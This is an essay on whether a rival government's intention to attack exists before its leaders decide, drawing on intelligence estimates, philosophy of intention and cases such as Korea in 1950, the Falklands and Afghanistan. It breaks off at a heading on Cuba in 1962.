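# Whether a rival's intentions exist before its leaders decide

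## What intelligence is asked to find before a surprise

Governments keep intelligence services largely to learn what other governments are going to do. This is hardest when a minister asks an analyst whether a rival will attack and the rival's leader has not yet decided.

American officials faced roughly this question in December 2021, while Russian troops gathered near Ukraine. On 1 December Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told reporters in Riga, "We don't know whether President Putin has made the decision to invade." He added that Washington did know Putin was building the capacity to invade quickly if he chose to, according to Air Force Times' *Blinken says Russia could move on Ukraine on short order* (2021). Six days later, at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), a reporter asked whether Putin had given President Biden any clarity about his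 intention. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, answered that the administration still did not believe Putin had decided.

Those answers differ more than they seem to. Blinken was describing a gap in American knowledge that better spying might fill. Sullivan was claiming that Putin had not yet made up his mind. If he was right, even the best-placed spy in Moscow could have reported only that Putin was undecided.

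### Estimates, capabilities and intentions

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment about something a service cannot look up, usually because part of it lies in the future. Estimates are a small share of what analysts do. Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard interviewed analysts across the American agencies for RAND's *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008) and found that the vast majority of the work was current and tactical.

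The National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative kind of American intelligence estimate. *Estimative Intelligence* (Ford 1993), a short history by a former CIA estimator, describes how the agencies make one. They pool all their evidence on a question, both secret and published, and examine it together. Then they describe the forces at work, where they expect events to go, and how particular contingencies would change that. An agency that disagrees can put its dissent in the text. The document stays on file, so later officers can check how well the estimators did. The first appeared in 1950, and Clark, in *Notes on Estimating*, counted more than a thousand over the next seventeen years.

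When analysts estimate whether a rival will attack, they try to assess its capabilities and its intentions separately. A capability is what the rival could do with the forces it has or could soon have. An intention is, roughly, a plan to act that the rival has settled on and that guides its further planning. Capabilities leave traces such as barracks, ships, fuel depots and exercises, but an intention may exist only in a few people's minds and a few documents. A leader could put the same tanks on the same border to invade or only to frighten someone.

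Analysts may be tempted to write about a rival's capabilities because these are easier to see than its intentions. "Current Capabilities of the Northern Korean Regime", a CIA paper issued on 19 June 1950, six days before North Korea invaded the South, described the North as strong enough to win limited objectives in a short campaign, including the capture of Seoul. A handful of junior analysts in Washington wanted the paper to carry a serious warning of possible invasion. According to Ford, they lost the argument, and the paper dealt with capabilities and left out North Korean intentions.

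Taiwan is a current example. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, judged in its *Annual Threat Assessment* that China's armed forces were making steady but uneven progress on the capabilities they would use to seize the island. It judged separately that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. It said that in deciding whether and how to use force, Beijing would consider, among other things, its military's readiness, Taiwan's actions, and whether the United States would intervene.

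The new judgment is compatible with what the Pentagon had said a few months before. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported the Pentagon's view that China was preparing to *be able* to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, which a government can do without planning to fight that year. Readers still found the two judgments hard to reconcile, and The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) took the new one as an apparent retreat.

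China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that the judgment about intentions was faulty. The Star noted that the public version did not explain the reasoning, so an outsider cannot tell whether the agencies have good evidence that no plan exists or merely lack evidence of one.

### Strategic surprise

A country suffers strategic surprise when a rival makes a move big enough to endanger the country's security and the country's leaders had not expected it in time to prepare. The standard American case is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Ford traces the estimating system back to Pearl Harbor, though the immediate cause was Korea, where American intelligence missed two attacks in a single year. The agencies missed the North's invasion in June, and in the autumn they failed to warn that tens of thousands of Chinese troops, who had been slipping into North Korea for weeks,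 were about to strike the American and UN forces advancing towards the Chinese border. The estimating system took its basic shape that autumn.

A missing fact is only one possible cause of surprise. The intelligence service may have the fact and misread it, or read it correctly and fail to convince anyone. American estimators in 1961 were willing to count failing to convince anyone as no less an intelligence failure than saying nothing. Ford's reasons why firm predictions are rare include scarce and ambiguous information and the analyst's preconceptions. Two of his other reasons bear more directly on an undecided rival. The people under study change their intentions, priorities and schedules while the analyst is studying them. The analyst's own government is also one of the players, and it often makes sensitive moves without telling the analyst.

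### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officers use the words "secret" and "mystery" to describe the difference between what Blinken said and what Sullivan said. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had recently chaired the National Intelligence Council, the body in charge of the national estimates, explained the terms to a federal commission on intelligence (*Testimony of Joseph Nye*, 1996). He said a secret is something you can steal, such as the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. Stealing doesn't help with a mystery, because the people you would steal from don't know the answer either. For example, Boris Yeltsin himself did not know whether he would still be in power in Russia a year later.

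Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, says "puzzle" where Nye says "secret". In *Risks and Riddles*, published in Smithsonian magazine, he writes that a puzzle has an answer even when you cannot find it, such as the number of missiles the Soviet Union had. A mystery has no definitive answer, because the answer depends on the future interaction of many factors, some of them unknown. The threat from terrorists is a mystery in this sense. It depends partly on the defender, because terrorists shape their plans to the gaps they find in the defences. Treverton thinks an analyst can only frame a mystery, by picking out the factors that matter and judging how they have interacted before. ODNI's list of what Beijing would weigh over Taiwan is a small example of such framing.

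Nye separates secrets from mysteries by whether anyone knows the answer, and Treverton by what the answer depends on. The two tests mostly give the same result, but Treverton does not keep to his own. In the same essay he calls the 9/11 hijackers' plan a mystery until they boarded the aircraft because, he says, the clues were buried in noise. The hijackers knew their plan, so by Nye's test it was a secret, though a hard one to pick out. It is better to keep "mystery" for questions that have no answer yet, not least because an intelligence service that has missed a difficult secret will find it convenient to call it a mystery.

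Whether a rival will attack is a mystery while its leader is still deciding. Once he decides to attack, which can happen overnight, his plan is a secret that a spy could in principle steal. He may still call the attack off, so even a stolen plan does not guarantee that it will happen. Whether he has decided, however, is a question that has an answer on almost any day. The answer may well be no, and a good enough source could report that.

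### What American estimators thought they could warn of in 1961

In April 1961 the American intelligence agencies estimated their own chances of foreseeing a Soviet attack. The first conclusion in the National Intelligence Estimate *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1961) is that US intelligence had no direct access to the proceedings of the highest Soviet decision-making bodies and might never get it. Ideally, according to the estimate, intelligence would tell the President that the Soviet Union intended to attack at a specific time and in a particular manner, early enough for him to act. To come near that ideal, the agencies would have needed prompt access to the top Soviet deliberations, or at least to the channels that carried decisions down to the next level.

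Without it, the estimators had to reason from what the Soviet Union visibly did. Early preparations would give the longest notice but would be ambiguous. Strengthening civil defence, for example, fits an intention to attack, but it fits an intention to threaten, deter, or be ready to retaliate just as well. Last-minute preparations would be much stronger evidence but would come too late to help. The estimators thought they could probably infer a *possible* intent to attack a few days or more ahead, and a *probable* intent, if at all, only a few hours ahead. They gave themselves better than even odds of noticing some part of an operation by 500 bombers and tankers before the aircraft reached the North American radar lines. They expected no warning of a carefully concealed force of 150 to 200, and saw virtually no chance of warning for ground-launched missiles.

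The drafters conceded that even with complete knowledge of Soviet physical preparations, they would not know at what level of readiness Moscow considered itself prepared for war, because they had not seen its war plans.

All of this assumes that the Soviet leaders have already decided to attack and are hiding it. A few pages later, the National Intelligence Estimate considers when they would decide. They might do so well in advance, in a calm period, which would give American intelligence a long time to collect signs of the decision. They might also decide at very short notice, perhaps because they wrongly believed an American attack was imminent. The estimators thought both considerably less likely than the range of cases in between, in which a crisis or local war that neither side had meant to turn into general war went so badly that Moscow chose to strike first. A source inside the Kremlin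 would have had months to discover a decision made well in advance. In the crisis cases, the same source might have spent most of the crisis listening to men who had not chosen general war and hoped to avoid it.

### The late-decision argument

People defend intelligence services after a surprise with the late-decision argument. In its simplest form, the argument is that intelligence could not have found the rival's intention because the rival decided too soon before acting. Until then, nobody in the rival's government had a settled plan to attack, so no agent, intercepted message or stolen paper could have revealed one. Whether this holds for a particular surprise depends on what the rival's leaders had settled and when, which has to be established from documents.

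The question matters most obviously for assigning blame after a surprise attack. If an inquiry finds in the rival's archives a plan settled months before the attack, it can fairly ask why nobody obtained it. If it finds that the leaders were still arguing in the final week, it has to ask whether the analysts had said the matter was undecided and identified what would decide it.

The argument also bears on which kinds of intelligence a government should fund. A source in the leader's private office is expensive and dangerous to run, but very valuable if the answer is there. Nye warned the commission that a service which concentrates on stealing secrets may overlook how much of the good analysis of mysteries comes from open sources. He estimated roughly that clandestine work would provide perhaps 90 percent of the solution to a question about North Korea, and perhaps 10 percent for one about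 the environment or AIDS. He added that analysis took less than a tenth of the intelligence budget, so the government could afford to have several agencies work on the same mystery separately. The 1961 estimators noted that some emergency intelligence measures, especially flights into Soviet airspace, could raise tension in a crisis or even provoke the attack they were meant to detect.

Another question is whether anyone can still change the rival's mind. Blinken also said in Riga that, despite the uncertainty about intention and timing, the allies had to prepare for every contingency while working to get Russia to reverse course (Gaouette, Hansler and Marquardt, *Blinken warns Russia of ‘severe consequences’ if it invades Ukraine*). Threats and offers can sometimes move a leader who has settled on war, but one who is still undecided would presumably give up less by holding back.

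A warning can also change the intentions analysts are trying to judge. The National Intelligence Estimate describes a sequence in which analysts give a preliminary warning, the government responds with diplomacy or by putting forces on alert, the Soviet leaders change their intentions, and the analysts then have to revise their warning. American analysts face the same problem over Taiwan. If Beijing's choice depends partly on whether the United States would intervene, they have to consider what Washington will do when they estimate what China will do.

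The same question arises for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, because governments want to know whether a rival has decided to race to build it first. ODNI judges that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, but that judgment does not establish whether anyone in Beijing has decided to race to build AGI. If nobody has, or if companies and ministries can carry a state into such a race without anyone deciding on it, a spy sent to find the decision would find nothing, however good their access.

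## What it takes for a leader to have an intention

Several things in a leader's head resemble an intention, and a spy who mistakes one of them for an intention will send home a wrong report. To tell them apart, suppose a premier's country claims an island governed by a neighbour, which has a powerful ally with a fleet close by. The neighbour's intelligence service wants to know whether the premier will invade.

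| Notion | What it is | The premier and the island |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An outcome that someone wants | She has wanted her country's flag over the island since she was a student. |
| Preference | A ranking of one option above another | She would rather get the island by treaty than by force, and would rather go without it than fight the ally. |
| Disposition | A stable tendency to choose in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the person has thought about them | She hits back at public humiliation. If the neighbour paraded captured sailors on television she would probably attack, though this has never occurred to her. |
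| Conditional plan | A settled plan to act if a stated condition comes about | She will land troops if the ally withdraws its fleet. |
| Intention | A plan to act that someone has settled on and that guides further planning | She will land troops in May, and she is arranging her other business around that. |
| Decision | The event by which an open question of what to do becomes settled | On a walk on 2 March she makes up her mind. |
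| Formal order | The recorded authorisation or command that puts a plan into effect | She signs the invasion order on 28 April. |

The order can come before the decision. The premier might sign it in April so that the troops can sail, while still unsure whether she will let them land, and decide only on the night before the planned landing.

Scholars of China's rise complain that their field fails to distinguish these notions. Writers on Chinese intentions have variously meant China's aspirations, motives, preferences, objectives or grand strategy, and some definitions mix what Beijing wants with how it would get it. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether China "intends" to take Taiwan. ODNI's judgment about 2027 is clearer than most because it concerns a plan and a date. Chinese leaders can want unification, prefer to get it without a war, and be ready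 to fight if Taiwan declares independence, without planning to invade in 2027. The date matters because a state may later change its plans, as the political scientist Sebastian Rosato points out.

### Settled plans

The definition of intention in the table follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans. On his account, someone who intends to do something normally regards the question of whether to do it as closed. She will do it when the time comes unless something changes her mind, and meanwhile she bases further plans on it. The plan can have gaps, so the premier may be settled on a landing in May without having chosen the beach.

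This makes an intention more than a very strong desire. The premier might want the island more than anything else and still be deciding whether to try to take it.

Bratman's account also suggests what an intelligence officer should look for. Luca Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, lists three of its requirements for anyone who has an intention. The premier must take the steps she believes necessary for a landing, so somebody has to find landing craft before May. She can't intend a landing that she believes impossible. And her intentions must fit together, so she can't also intend to send the same marines to an exercise abroad that month. If the officer sees none of these adjustments, either the premier hasn't settled on a landing or she is hiding it from the people who would make them. If he does see them, she may still only be hedging, by building the capacity to land quickly while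 leaving open whether to do it.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can intend an action without doing anything about it. Donald Davidson came to think this is possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates his view with a reviewer who intends to write about a book she has yet to open. Michael Thompson, who works in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe, holds that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. If Davidson is right, the premier could have a complete intention that has left no trace outside her mind. If Thompson is right, the spy would still have little more to observe, since Thompson allows that the progress may be too slight for anyone to remark on.

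### Conditional plans

Ferrero's paper begins by distinguishing two readings of "If the ally withdraws its fleet, the premier will invade." The sentence can be a report of a plan she has now, or a forecast that the withdrawal would lead her to form an intention she doesn't yet have. Her chief of staff could make that forecast correctly even if the premier had never thought about the fleet. Only the plan counts as a conditional intention. Ferrero argues that such an intention is in full force before its condition is met, so the premier must already keep enough landing craft ready to act if the fleet goes, which a mere forecast about her would not require.

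She might also have thought that invasion would be best if the fleet left, then put the papers away to sleep on it. Ferrero says that someone who stops there has suspended her reasoning and has not yet adopted any intention, even a conditional one. A spy who photographed her notes that evening could easily report a plan she does not have.

The same caution applies to the contingency plans that military staffs write. Kirk Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, describes a conditional intention as a commitment to a contingency plan, and staff plans often lack that commitment. The premier's navy may have a detailed scheme for taking the island, filed with schemes for wars that nobody in the capital expects to fight. The scheme becomes her conditional plan only if she is committed to carrying it out when the condition is met.

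Some conditions do not make a plan conditional in this sense. If the premier says "we land in May if the sea is calm enough for the boats", she intends to land and is warning that she may be unable to. Ferrero calls this an enabling condition. The withdrawal of the ally's fleet is a different kind of condition if she could land while the fleet was there but has chosen not to, because it then limits the circumstances in which she intends to act. An analyst who hears an "if" should find out which kind of condition it introduces.

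Stalin had a conditional plan in the spring of 1950. According to Stueck (2010), in *The United States and the Origins of the Korean War*, when the North Korean leader Kim Il-sung visited Moscow between 30 March and 25 April, Stalin approved an attack on the South, but only if Mao Zedong also consented. Mao did, perhaps grudgingly, in mid-May. Early that month, someone who could read Stalin's mind would have learned that he was prepared to support an attack if Mao agreed, but not whether Mao would agree.

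Ferrero thinks that nearly all intentions carry unstated conditions, since hardly anyone is ready to do a thing no matter what happens. Even if the premier has signed an order to land in May, she would probably drop the plan if the ally moved three aircraft carriers into the strait. Ferrero argues that if a condition becomes impossible, the plan is moot and the person has to think again. If the ally signs a permanent basing treaty, the premier's plan to invade when the ally withdraws is moot, but it doesn't follow that she now intends to leave the island alone.

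### Two plans for one end

A leader may also be pursuing two plans when she can carry out only one. Richard Holton, in his annotated *Bibliography*, says that a "partial intention" relates to an ordinary intention much as partial belief relates to full belief. Avery Archer quotes Holton's example in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* Your library books are so overdue that the library is about to suspend your borrowing privileges. You could return them on the way home, but you will probably forget, so you also pack your laptop to renew them online. You take both to a seminar, confident that you will keep your privileges one way or the other. Holton calls an intention partial when the person has at least one alternative intention aimed at the same end.

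The premier could be in this position if she had resolved to have the island by the end of her term and was both suing for it in an international court and preparing a landing. Archer objects that Holton describes the cases a theory of partial intention should explain but does not supply the theory. He thinks the ordinary notion of intention is enough if we say that the person intends to *try* each route. On either view, an intelligence officer would find that the premier has settled on her goal and is pursuing two plans for reaching it, but has not yet decided whether to invade. She is more committed than a leader who is hedging and has not decided whether to take the island at all.

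### The full-access test

Under the full-access test, a government had an intention on a given day if someone who could read every paper and every mind in that government that day would have found the answer to a question about what it would do. This imaginary reader cannot see the future or read the minds of other governments. Whether a real spy could have had such access doesn't matter, because the test concerns only what was there to find.

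Suppose an analyst wants to know on 1 April whether the premier will invade in May. If she already has a settled plan, the answer is a secret, although she could still change her mind.

An analyst may find that the leader has only a conditional plan. He can then report what she will do if the ally's fleet leaves, but the ally decides whether it does.

He may find no plan of either kind, only dispositions. He reads that she fears looking weak, distrusts her admirals, and has backed down in two earlier crises. From these he can estimate what she would do if the neighbour paraded her sailors on television. But he would be predicting her choice in a case she has never considered, so she could not confirm the prediction by looking into her own mind.

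Someone who could read the premier's papers and mind may also find nothing that settles what she will do. Her advisers may be evenly split, her own preference may change during the day, and her decision may depend on who is in the room when news arrives. Holton's work on choice suggests that such cases need not be unusual. He argues that people often can't work out which option is best but choose anyway, and that their judgment about what is best often comes after the choice. He does not think this conflicts with determinism. Perhaps some physical fact about the premier's brain settles what she will do, but the beliefs and wishes available to the reader do not.

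The boundary between the last two results is blurred. A disposition may make invasion nearly certain or only a little more likely than not, and reasonable people will differ over how likely it must make invasion to answer the question. The result also depends on when the test is applied. The same reader might find nothing in March and a settled plan in April, so anyone who says that a rival "had not decided" should give the date they mean.

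### Truman and Korea, June 1950

Scholars were studying surprise in the Korean War by 1962, when DeWeerd published *Strategic surprise in the Korean war*. The North's attack surprised Washington, but Washington's response also surprised Moscow, so the full-access test can be applied to the United States too. Could a Soviet spy who read every American document on Korea in the spring of 1950 have learned that President Truman would fight for the South?

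Most of what he read would have suggested that Truman would not. In September 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the United States had "little strategic interest" in keeping troops and bases in Korea. They expected any offensive on the Asian mainland to bypass the peninsula, and thought air power based in Japan and Okinawa could deal with any threat from there. Earlier that year they had ranked Korea above only the Philippines in strategic importance. As Stueck recounts, the last American combat units left in June 1949, and the government offered South Korea neither a security treaty nor a public promise of protection. In an emergency there, General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Tokyo, was responsible only for evacuating Americans.

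On 12 January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly described an American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that ran from the Aleutian Islands through the Ryukyus to the Philippines. Costlow (2025), in *Opportunistic Aggression in the Past and Lessons for Today*, notes that Korea was outside it. Costlow adds that Kim Il Sung already wanted to invade the South, but that the speech may have affected his timing.

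But a careful spy would also have found a few papers that gave reasons to defend South Korea. In 1949 Omar Bradley, then the Army's chief of staff, presented a study of what the United States might do if the North attacked. The study called sending troops militarily "unsound", but said "political considerations" might justify it if the United Nations gave its support. The State Department had long argued that American prestige was at stake in Korea. In April 1947 military planners similarly wrote that losing there would damage American standing throughout the world. In the same paper, they suggested that Washington might avoid the damage, and even gain standing in western Europe, by announcing that it was giving up on Korea to concentrate on more important places.

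The spy could have reported that the Americans had no plan to fight for Korea, but he would have had to be more careful about saying they had a plan *not* to fight. The government had refused to commit itself in advance, which didn't necessarily rule out fighting. Bradley's study left the choice open, but it only listed options, and nobody had committed the President to any of them. So the spy would have found neither an intention to intervene nor a conditional plan to do so.

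Stalin may have had such a spy. Stueck thinks Stalin believed the Americans would not intervene, partly because of Acheson's speech and possibly because of Soviet espionage in Washington. If he did have a spy there, the spy may have reported the papers accurately and still helped to mislead him. Stalin did allow for being wrong, and expected his new ally in Beijing to counter any American move.

The attack began on 25 June, Korean time. It was still Saturday the 24th in Missouri when Acheson called Truman in his library with the news, a little after ten in the evening, according to the New Statesman. American leaders suspected that the Soviet bloc was testing their resolve and might be about to invade elsewhere, and Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, writes that they felt compelled to respond forcefully. Truman took the matter to the UN Security Council. By the 27th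 he had ordered air and naval forces to support the South, but he did not commit ground troops until the 30th, so even an observer inside the White House on the first night would have found no decision to send them.

Truman's policy on Taiwan also changed that week, but in that case a full-access reader would have found a decision already made. Berglund (2013) writes that by 1950 Truman expected a Chinese Communist invasion of the island and had decided to stop supporting Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who held it. Shortly after the attack on Korea, he sent the Seventh Fleet to patrol the Taiwan Strait. A spy could have reported the earlier decision correctly, and the report would still have been out of date by the end of June.

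In *The Nature of Foreign Policy* (1962), the historian Ernest May used Korea to distinguish two kinds of policy. Officials reach a *calculated* policy by weighing costs and benefits in a particular case, as the Joint Chiefs did when they asked what Korea was worth in a general war with the Soviet Union. An *axiomatic* policy follows from a broad principle that officials no longer question. For Truman's generation, one such principle was that the democracies had brought on the Second World War by appeasing aggressors. Most of what officials had written about Korea was calculated policy, but when the North invaded, Truman and his advisers acted on the axiom about appeasement.

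In the terms of the full-access test, the axiom was a disposition. It was strong and widely shared, but before June nobody had turned it into a plan for Korea. Robert Jervis points out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that actors often cannot predict their own behaviour. If the spy could have questioned American officials as well as read their papers, some would probably have told him sincerely that the United States would stay out.

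### Preferences that people form while choosing

Psychologists have evidence that people sometimes have no preference until someone asks them to choose. In the classic experiment, reported in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One bet in a typical pair gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

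In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, 127 of 173 participants put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. If they had been relying on a fixed ranking, they would have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people choosing pay more attention to the odds. Before being asked, a participant might have had no preference between the bets that held for both questions.

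This finding may not fully apply to heads of government. The participants chose between small gambles that meant nothing to them, with no advisers and little time. A premier who has thought about an island for thirty years very likely prefers some outcomes to others, and her staff can point out when she contradicts herself. But higher stakes alone do not seem to prevent reversals, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar ones among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Advisers can also make the problem worse, because they decide which options a leader sees and how to describe them. I expect the finding to apply best to choices that a leader has never faced before and has to make within days.

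Korea in June 1950 was such a choice. In 1947 military planners had ranked Korea near the bottom of the claims on a shrinking budget. In 1950 Truman had to decide whether to let an invasion succeed. The two questions got opposite answers, much as pricing and choosing did in the experiment. This is only an analogy, because different people were answering in 1950, and they had learned something new about Soviet boldness from the invasion.

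### Were Truman's dispositions there to be read?

A sceptic could reply that Truman's choice was fairly predictable. In March 1947 he had asked Congress for $400 million to help Greece and Turkey resist communism. His diplomats kept saying that American credibility was at stake in Korea. Stueck describes him as paying relatively little attention to foreign policy until a crisis came, which would have been a good reason to discount policy papers written in calmer times. On this view, the spy should have studied Truman instead of the policy papers.

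The sceptic is right that there can be evidence of what a government will do even when it has no plan. If Soviet analysts concluded that Washington would not fight because it had no plan to, they made a mistake that better analysis could have corrected.

But Truman's other dispositions suggested that he would not intervene. He was a fiscal conservative who had capped military spending. He had not sent an army to stop the Communists from winning mainland China in 1949, and he was ready to let them take Taiwan. Anyone weighing his record in May 1950 would have had good reasons for either forecast. The reasons for expecting intervention look decisive now largely because we know he intervened.

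The form of the attack probably mattered too. The Americans had kept withdrawing from South Korea despite guerrilla uprisings in several provinces. An open invasion with Soviet-supplied tanks was much easier to see as a repeat of the aggression of the 1930s. Bradley's study had made UN backing a condition of sending troops, and that backing was available because the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council and could not veto it. Even someone who knew Truman's character perfectly would have had to foresee these circumstances to predict his decision.

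By the full-access test, Washington therefore had only dispositions about Korea in the spring of 1950. A good Soviet analyst could have reported that Washington had no plan to fight for South Korea, that nothing in the files committed Truman to staying out, and that an open invasion might well lead him to intervene.

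## The argument that surprise decisions were made too late to find

Spelled out in premises, the late-decision argument runs like this.

1. The rival made the decision shortly before the act.
2. Before the decision, the rival had no intention to act.
3. Intelligence can find only what exists.
4. So the failure to foresee the act was not a failure of intelligence.

Whether a decision came late, and whether anything like an intention came before it, are historical questions, and the answers differ from case to case. People who defend intelligence services with this argument can point to the Argentine landing in the Falklands in 1982, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 support the argument much less well.

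### The Falklands, 1982

The best-known official version of the late-decision argument is in the *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), usually called the Franks Report. Argentina claims the Falkland Islands, which Britain governs, and Argentine troops seized them on 2 April 1982. Margaret Thatcher's government then appointed a committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Franks to examine how British ministers had handled the dispute. The committee had every intelligence report on the islands since the start of 1981. It found that the junta, the three service commanders who ruled Argentina, had decided to invade very late, and concluded that the British government "not only did not, but could not, have had earlier warning". It thought the junta had probably given the order on 31 March or 1 April, and repeated a report that the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, put the final decision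 at 7 p.m. local time on 1 April.

The Argentines held their own inquiry under General Benjamín Rattenbach. According to its report, reprinted by the Instituto de Relaciones Internacionales (2007), the junta resolved on 26 March to land on 1 April or, failing that, on the 2nd or 3rd. That was seven days before the landing, whereas Costa Méndez's version leaves only a few hours.

Planning had started months earlier. Admiral Jorge Anaya was the navy's member of the junta. In *Malvinas*, his later defence of the war, Anaya (1992) says that on 22 December 1981 he ordered his staff to update the plans the navy had kept since 1968 for occupying the islands. On 12 January the junta gave three senior officers the job of planning a landing in case negotiations failed. According to the Rattenbach commission, they worked almost without assistants and wrote their papers by hand. The first timetable ruled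 out a landing before 9 July. The junta later moved the earliest date up to 15 May, with at least fifteen days' notice. On 16 March the commanders approved the plan and told the joint staff to work out what to do if Britain fought back. The joint staff were still working on this on 26 March, when the decision to land took them by surprise.

On 19 March Argentine workers landed on South Georgia, another British island, to dismantle old whaling stations for scrap, and Britain sent a ship with marines to remove them. All three commanders and Costa Méndez told the Rattenbach commission that this crisis brought on the decision to invade. The Franks committee also blamed violent protests against the junta in Buenos Aires on the night of 30 March. Those may have made the commanders more determined, but they came too late to have caused the decision on the 26th.

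The two inquiries may be describing different stages of one decision. On 1 April British intelligence learned that the Argentine leaders had decided at the end of March to invade unless Britain made a constructive proposal by the end of the week, which meant agreeing to discuss a transfer of sovereignty within a set period. If that report was right, the junta had a conditional plan that week and only let it go ahead on the evening of 1 April. Costa Méndez is very unlikely to have been describing the junta's first decision to invade, because the landing force had sailed on 28 March and London learned on 31 March that the Argentines had chosen the early morning of 2 April for action.

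By the full-access test, on 25 March the junta had a plan to take the islands but did not yet intend to use it in April. It had formed that intention by the next evening. The Franks committee was right about March except for its last six days.

On 29 March, British intelligence received reports that Argentina was preparing an amphibious force and was going to reconnoitre a beach. The same batch of reports, which reflected the view of Argentine officials, described the occupation of an outlying island in April, not a full invasion. Those officials may not have known what the three-man junta had decided on Friday 26 March. On the morning of 31 March, British analysts wrote that Argentina did not wish to be the first to use force, but by that evening the Defence Secretary had the date of the invasion.

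Even a perfect source in the junta's meeting on 26 March would have been too late for Britain to get a nuclear submarine to the Falklands in time. The journey took about two weeks, so London would have had to order one south by 19 March, a week before the junta decided. A threat could have been delivered faster, and The Spectator (1987) reported that "doves" in the Argentine navy still insisted that an unequivocal threat to send a task force could have stopped the junta in the final days. By the last evening, it was probably too late even for that. President Reagan telephoned General Galtieri, the army commander and president, and told him that Britain would treat an attack as cause for war, but Galtieri went ahead.

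### China's entry into Korea, 1950

Mao Zedong took longer to decide, and reversed himself along the way. In July 1950 the Chinese leadership began assembling an army of about a quarter of a million men near the Korean border as a hedge, and in August Mao told it to get ready to fight. At the start of October, with the North Koreans in full retreat, Stalin and Kim Il-sung asked for Chinese troops. On the 3rd the Soviet ambassador reported that Mao had declined to send them for now. Many of Mao's colleagues opposed intervening, but after two days of argument they agreed to it on 5 October, and Mao issued the formal order on the 8th.

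Premier Zhou Enlai had gone to the Black Sea to arrange Soviet air cover, but then learned that the Soviet air force would not be ready to fight over Korea for some time. On 12 October Mao halted the troops. On the 13th the leadership decided to send them in anyway, and the army began crossing the Yalu river on the evening of the 19th.

The CIA finished an estimate on Chinese intervention on 12 October, the day Mao halted the troops. Its analysts judged that a full-scale intervention was possible but not probable in 1950, unless the Soviet Union had decided on global war. They thought the best time militarily to intervene had passed and that Beijing feared a war with the United States.

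No spy could have established that day what China would do. Stalin also got it wrong, although he was negotiating directly with Zhou. On 13 October he told Kim that the Chinese had refused to send troops and that Kim should prepare to evacuate Korea, but within a day he had to withdraw the advice.

This is about as good a case as the late-decision argument has, but it still doesn't excuse the estimate. If the Chinese leaders were undecided, "not probable" was a claim about how they would decide, and there was good evidence against it. On 3 October Zhou had told the Indian ambassador that China would step in if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. Officials in Washington mostly thought he was bluffing. By 9 October American troops had crossed in force, and a Chinese army was on the Yalu. The CIA could not have reported a decision on 12 October,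 but it could have said that intervention was more likely than it did.

The argument also does not excuse the American failure to foresee the Chinese offensive in late November. From 19 October the Chinese army was already in Korea, and its presence was a very large secret that existed to be found.

### Afghanistan, 1979

In March 1979, a rebellion in the city of Herat frightened Afghanistan's communist government into asking for Soviet troops. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed the request over three days and refused. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his colleagues that only Soviet troops could save the Afghan revolution, but that sending them was out of the question. A spy reading the minutes that spring would have found a fairly settled plan not to invade.

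The changes were mostly in Kabul. In September Hafizullah Amin overthrew Nur Muhammad Taraki, the president Moscow had backed, and in October Amin's men killed him. Andropov and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, came to fear that Amin would turn to the Americans. A handful of leaders met in Leonid Brezhnev's office on 8 December, and two days later Ustinov told the general staff to get forces ready. On the 12th the Politburo approved the operation in a handwritten resolution in which the country appears only as "A". Soviet troops crossed the border in strength thirteen days later, on the 25th.

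The Politburo decided late, but American intelligence was able to give warning before it did. According to the CIA's *A Review of Intelligence Performance in Afghanistan*, the agency's director, Stansfield Turner, wrote to the National Security Council on 14 September that small Soviet combat units might already have arrived in Afghanistan. Six days later, almost three months before the Politburo's decision, he urged that a committee discuss how the United States would react if the Soviets moved in. He could not report a Soviet intention to invade, but he could see the Soviet military presence growing and a client government breaking down.

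After the resolution of 12 December, the Americans had a secret decision to discover but little time to do it. *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* (MacEachin 2007), a study by a former head of analysis at the CIA, opens on Christmas Eve, when reports of a huge Soviet airlift reached Washington twelve days after the resolution. The flights into Afghanistan surged the next morning, when the invasion was already under way.

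### Cuba, 1962

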